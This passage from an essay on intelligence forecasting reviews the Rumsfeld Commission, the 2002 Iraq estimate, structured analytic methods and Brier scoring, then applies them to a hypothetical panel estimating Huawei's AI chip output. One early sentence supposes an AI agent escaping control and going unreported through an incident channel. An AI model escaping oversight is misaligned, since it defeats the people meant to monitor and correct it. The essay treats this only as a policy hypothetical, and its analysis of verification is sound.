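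This dispute depends on how much computing power a decisive system would need and how quickly its advantage would grow, and nobody knows either. If the system would need hundreds of thousands of chips for a year, monitors would have a good chance of finding the effort in time. If a few thousand chips and a better algorithm would be enough, perhaps no inspection that both governments could accept would make each confident enough that the other was complying. A state that believed this could reasonably refuse a freeze, but it should then explain how continuing the race would be safer, since the rival could use the same few thousand chips without a freeze.

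The argument is much weaker against modest agreements. If China failed to report an escaped AI agent through the incident channel, the United States would miss a warning that it wouldn't have received without the channel either. Fear of a decisive hidden program is therefore no reason to require inspections before agreeing to the channel.

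## Can outside reviews of intelligence be made more reliable?

An outside panel can stop an intelligence agency from repeating a mistake it has grown comfortable with. Team B's sponsors complained of real underestimates, but the panel's own forecasts of Soviet weapons were mostly too high. Congress tried outside review again in the 1990s, on missile threats from smaller countries, and Pentagon officials tried a less open version before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Psychologists have since tested several ways to improve forecasts, including some on working intelligence analysts.

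### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995 the American intelligence agencies estimated that no country besides the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. Many Republicans in Congress wanted a national missile defense and thought the agencies were playing down the danger. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment* suggested that the Clinton administration had framed the question to get a reassuring answer. The complaint had some merit, since the question left out Alaska and Hawaii.

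Robert Gates, a former CIA director, led the first outside review. He broadly accepted the forecast and found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process", as PBS quotes him. Congress then created a second panel under Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense who would soon hold the post again. The Republican majority named six of the panel's nine members. The members included Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, but also the physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime critic of missile defense, and Lee Butler, a retired general who had called for abolishing nuclear weapons. All nine endorsed the panel's findings.

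The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary*, published on 15 July 1998, warned that North Korea and Iran could "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the necessary missiles, and Iraq within ten. It added that Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years.

The commission had asked how close each country might be to a first long-range flight, and how it could get there. Besides tests and production, it looked at "inputs", such as the foreign technology a country sought and what it gave up to hide its work. This required analysts to extrapolate beyond what the evidence firmly supported. The members defended the method by saying narrower assessments had lagged behind real programs by two to eight years. Inputs are good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of success, as Team B's paper on submarine detection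 had shown.

On 31 August, less than seven weeks later, North Korea launched a rocket, the Taepo Dong-1, over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but it had a third stage that American analysts had not known about. The launch supported the commission's warning about surprise more than its warning about speed. Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer in charge of the subject, told senators that the agencies had expected North Korea to begin testing its Taepo Dong missiles years earlier than it did (Walpole (1999), in *Prepared Testimony by Robert Walpole Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing*).

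| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1995: no new missile threat to the contiguous states before 2010 | correct |
| 1998: North Korea and Iran could succeed within about five years of a decision | no ICBM flight test by either country by mid-2003 |
| 1999: by 2015, an ICBM threat most likely from North Korea, probably from Iran, possibly from Iraq | no successful ICBM test by any of them by 2015 |

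North Korea's longer-range Taepo Dong-2 exploded 40 seconds into its first flight in July 2006, according to the South China Morning Post's *Key dates in North Korea’s missile development*. The country first tested an ICBM successfully on 4 July 2017 (Davenport, 2017, *North Korea’s ICBM Presents ‘Global Threat’*), 19 years after the commission's warning.

The commission's defenders can point out that North Korea suspended long-range tests from 1999 to 2005, and that the five-year estimate started only once a country decided to build an ICBM. But the commission had also written that North Korea was "working hard" on the Taepo Dong-2 and could test it within six months of deciding to. The forecast for Iran is harder to judge because nobody knows whether Iran ever decided to build an ICBM. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that Iran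 could have a militarily viable one by 2035 if it chose to. In March 2026 American officials said that Iran had fired two missiles toward the base at Diego Garcia, almost 4,000 kilometers away. Iran denied it, and SIPRI notes that one missile reportedly failed and the other was shot down. That distance is well short of the 5,500 kilometers that defines an ICBM.

A forecast whose timeline starts with a decision outsiders can't see is almost impossible to refute, because if no missile appears, the rival may not have decided yet. Readers can also easily miss that the timeline depends on this decision. Greg Thielmann, who had run the State Department intelligence office responsible for missile proliferation, argues that the commission's language made it sound as though the five years had already begun (*Rumsfeld Reprise*).

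Thielmann also blames the commission's report and the North Korean launch for creating the political momentum that led the United States to withdraw from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. His bureau had dissented from the more alarming estimates, so he was defending its record as well as checking the commission's. George W. Bush had campaigned for missile defense and might have left the treaty anyway. But the commission gave supporters of withdrawal a unanimous finding, even though not all its members supported their policy.

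### Putting "could" next to "likely"

In September 1999 the U.S. Intelligence Community (1999) tried to describe both the missile threats that were likely, as earlier official estimates had, and those that were possible, as the Rumsfeld Commission had. One agency objected that giving so much attention to missiles that countries "could" develop made implausible ones seem credible. The Carnegie Endowment called the resulting strain on analysts "The Rumsfeld Effect".

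The idea was sound but poorly executed. Thielmann complains that the estimate put possible threats ahead of probable ones, so readers learned that Iraq could test an ICBM "in a few years" before they learned what analysts expected it to do. The estimate also began dating a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment. Walpole reasonably explained that a hostile country might make threats with a single tested missile, and he acknowledged that the change made the projected dates a few years earlier. Anyone comparing the new dates with the old ones could wrongly conclude that missile programs had sped up.

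### The Iraq estimates of 2002

In October 2002 the agencies said in an NIE, written in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

This error, too, began partly as a correction of an earlier one. The agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want Saddam Hussein to fool them again. Many analysts took the failure to find weapons as a sign that he was hiding them. The agencies also relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, although they had never questioned him themselves.

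The Rumsfeld Commission had presented a worst case as a possibility, but the Iraq estimate presented one as the agencies' actual judgment, in several places with "high confidence". A few specialists disagreed. Energy Department experts thought that aluminum tubes Iraq was buying suited rockets better than uranium centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But nobody had organized a Team B to argue that Iraq might be weaker than it looked, and the Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that the agencies had not used their own procedures for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the opposite.

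The Pentagon did organize a review, but it pushed in the other direction. Staff under Douglas Feith, the undersecretary for policy, reread intelligence reports about Iraq and al-Qaeda and concluded that the two had a close, mature relationship. The CIA thought the evidence showed only scattered contacts, and the 9/11 Commission later found no sign of operational cooperation. Feith's staff briefed the CIA's director in August 2002 and White House officials in September. The White House briefing included a slide criticizing how the intelligence agencies had assessed the evidence. The staff had left that slide out of the CIA briefing.

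In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general called this work legal but "inappropriate", because the staff had given policymakers an intelligence judgment without making clear that the agencies disagreed. Feith answered that policy officials have a right to criticize intelligence. They do, but the people they criticize need a chance to reply to the same audience. Team B's members at least had to argue face to face with the analysts who wrote the NIE.

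### Tests of structured methods

After Iraq, American agencies told analysts to use structured techniques more. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should make it harder to collect support for a favorite theory, and it might have helped Team B.

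Experiments on Heuer's method have been disappointing. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem whose correct probabilities were known. Half had just learned the method and used it. The other half, who worked however they liked, were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts using the method skipped some of its steps, and saw only mixed evidence that it reduced bias toward a favored explanation. These studies give little reason to rely on the method, though they were short exercises by newly trained people and don't rule out that it sometimes helps.

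A simple statistical correction worked much better. In the first study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the analysts' answers reduced the average error by 61%.

Research on small groups also supports appointing panel members who hold different views over assigning someone to argue them. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a group member who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one who only played devil's advocate, though the groups were not made up of intelligence officers.

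### Numbers instead of words

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the wording.

Numbers make such disagreements visible and allow scoring. The usual measure is the Brier score,

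(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The 1999 missile estimate shows the problem with stating likelihood in words. Analysts could not agree on when Iran would test an ICBM able to threaten the United States, so the estimate included three views. The percentages here are one possible translation of its wording.

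| Chance of an Iranian ICBM test by 2015 | As a number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | 85% | 0.72 |
| "better than even" | 60% | 0.36 |
| "less than an even chance" | 40% | 0.16 |

The least alarmed analysts come out best, but one outcome is weak evidence of skill, and a different translation would change the scores.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded almost 900,000 numerical forecasts of world events to the broad categories that intelligence agencies use, such as "likely". The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained real information.

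### Forecasting tournaments

Those forecasts came from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on subjects such as elections, wars and treaties, and the organizers scored every answer. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned people to different conditions. Less than an hour of training in probability reduced errors by 6 to 11%. Working in teams helped too, as did grouping the best performers together.

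Many people have repeated a claim that the best volunteer forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market on a classified network, where they traded on the same questions. Reviewers at Arb Research later attributed much of the difference to how the organizers combined the volunteers' forecasts, so the 30% figure does not prove that amateurs are better than analysts.

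Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared the same classified market with ordinary intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. The reports expressed likelihood in words, not numbers, so Stastny and Lehner had to ask readers what probability each one implied. Mandel objected that the readers' guesses might account for some of the reports' errors.

Analysts can forecast well when they use numerical probabilities in their normal work. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they distinguished very well between events that would happen and events that would not. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, especially on the questions that mattered most to policymakers.

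Most of these forecasts covered months or a few years, while a forecast of a rival's weapons may cover ten years. Forecasts are usually less accurate the further ahead they reach, but Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, and his colleagues found that specialists beat other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years.

### One claim about AI chips

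Suppose an official says that American export controls are useless because Huawei could make three million AI chips in 2027. The numbers that follow are invented, except those for the materials each chip needs.

The Senate's 1978 report on Team B criticized the one-sided selection of its members. A review panel should include people who expect a high figure, people who expect a low one, and engineers who know chip and memory production. People have used both high and low estimates of Huawei's output to justify policies, so the panel also needs supporters and opponents of export controls. Nobody whose employer sells chips to China should join. Each member should write down a probability before the first discussion, so that their starting views are on record even if they later agree.

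The panel must then define what counts as a chip. It might count finished processors equivalent to the Ascend 910C and exclude loose dies. It should put its best estimate and the worst case in the same table at the front of its report.

| | Chips in 2027 | Probability | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 900,000 | 80% chance of 600,000 to 1.5 million | 1.8 million dies, 7.2 million memory stacks |
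| Worst case | 3 million | 2% chance of at least this many | 6 million dies, 24 million memory stacks |

Others can use the last column to check the worst case. Even if Huawei still had all 13 million memory stacks that SemiAnalysis thought it had collected, it would need 11 million more to make three million chips.

Next, the panel should name evidence that would lower its estimate. Suppose members give a 10% chance that Huawei will make more than 1.5 million chips. They agree that if it is on course to do so, there is an 80% chance that analysts will see Chinese factories selling large amounts of fast memory by July. If it is not, the chance is only 10%. If July comes and nobody has seen such sales, the probability should fall to

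(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%.

If analysts do see them, it should rise to about 47%. If these figures are recorded beforehand, nobody could later treat a failure to find factories as proof that they are hidden without admitting that they had changed their argument.

In 2028 someone outside the panel should score the forecasts. If Huawei made 900,000 chips, a member who had put the chance of more than 1.5 million at 10% would score 0.01, and a member who had put it at 70% would score 0.49. If Huawei made two million, their scores would be 0.81 and 0.09. The panel should forecast several thresholds and dates, because a member could do well on a single question by luck.

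These steps would have helped some past reviews more than others. A best estimate printed beside the Rumsfeld Commission's five-year warning would have shown readers how likely the danger was. It would have done little for the Iraq NIE, whose best estimate was itself wrong. A panel with real dissenters and a list of findings that would count against hidden weapons might have helped more in that case, especially after United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles.

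### What the safeguards cost

Secrecy limits how well forecasts can be scored. Without an audited count from Huawei, the scorers in 2028 might have to rely on another estimate, perhaps from the same analysts. If the list of indicators leaked, China could hide the memory factories or stage misleading evidence. The agencies can score forecasts and indicators while keeping them classified, as the CIA did in its 1989 review of Soviet missile forecasts, but then the public has to trust a summary.

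Panels with mixed views can agree on vague conclusions. The Rumsfeld Commission's members disagreed about missile defense but still reached unanimous conclusions, perhaps because people with very different expectations could all accept a sentence about what a country "could" do after a decision that outsiders might not know about. Publishing each member's probabilities would discourage such vagueness, although some experts might refuse to serve if a wrong number would hurt their reputations.

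Forecasts of rare disasters are the hardest to score. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a rival will secretly break an AI agreement in a dangerous way, and another thinks it is 5%. The chance of 20 years without such a breach is 82% by the first estimate (0.99²⁰) and 36% by the second (0.95²⁰). So 20 years without a breach would favor the first analyst by only a little more than two to one, and an undetected breach would invalidate even that comparison. Reviewers can score the same analysts on more frequent events, such as chip output, new data centers and model releases. A good record on those is a reason to listen to an analyst about a secret breach, but it does not show that the analyst can predict one.
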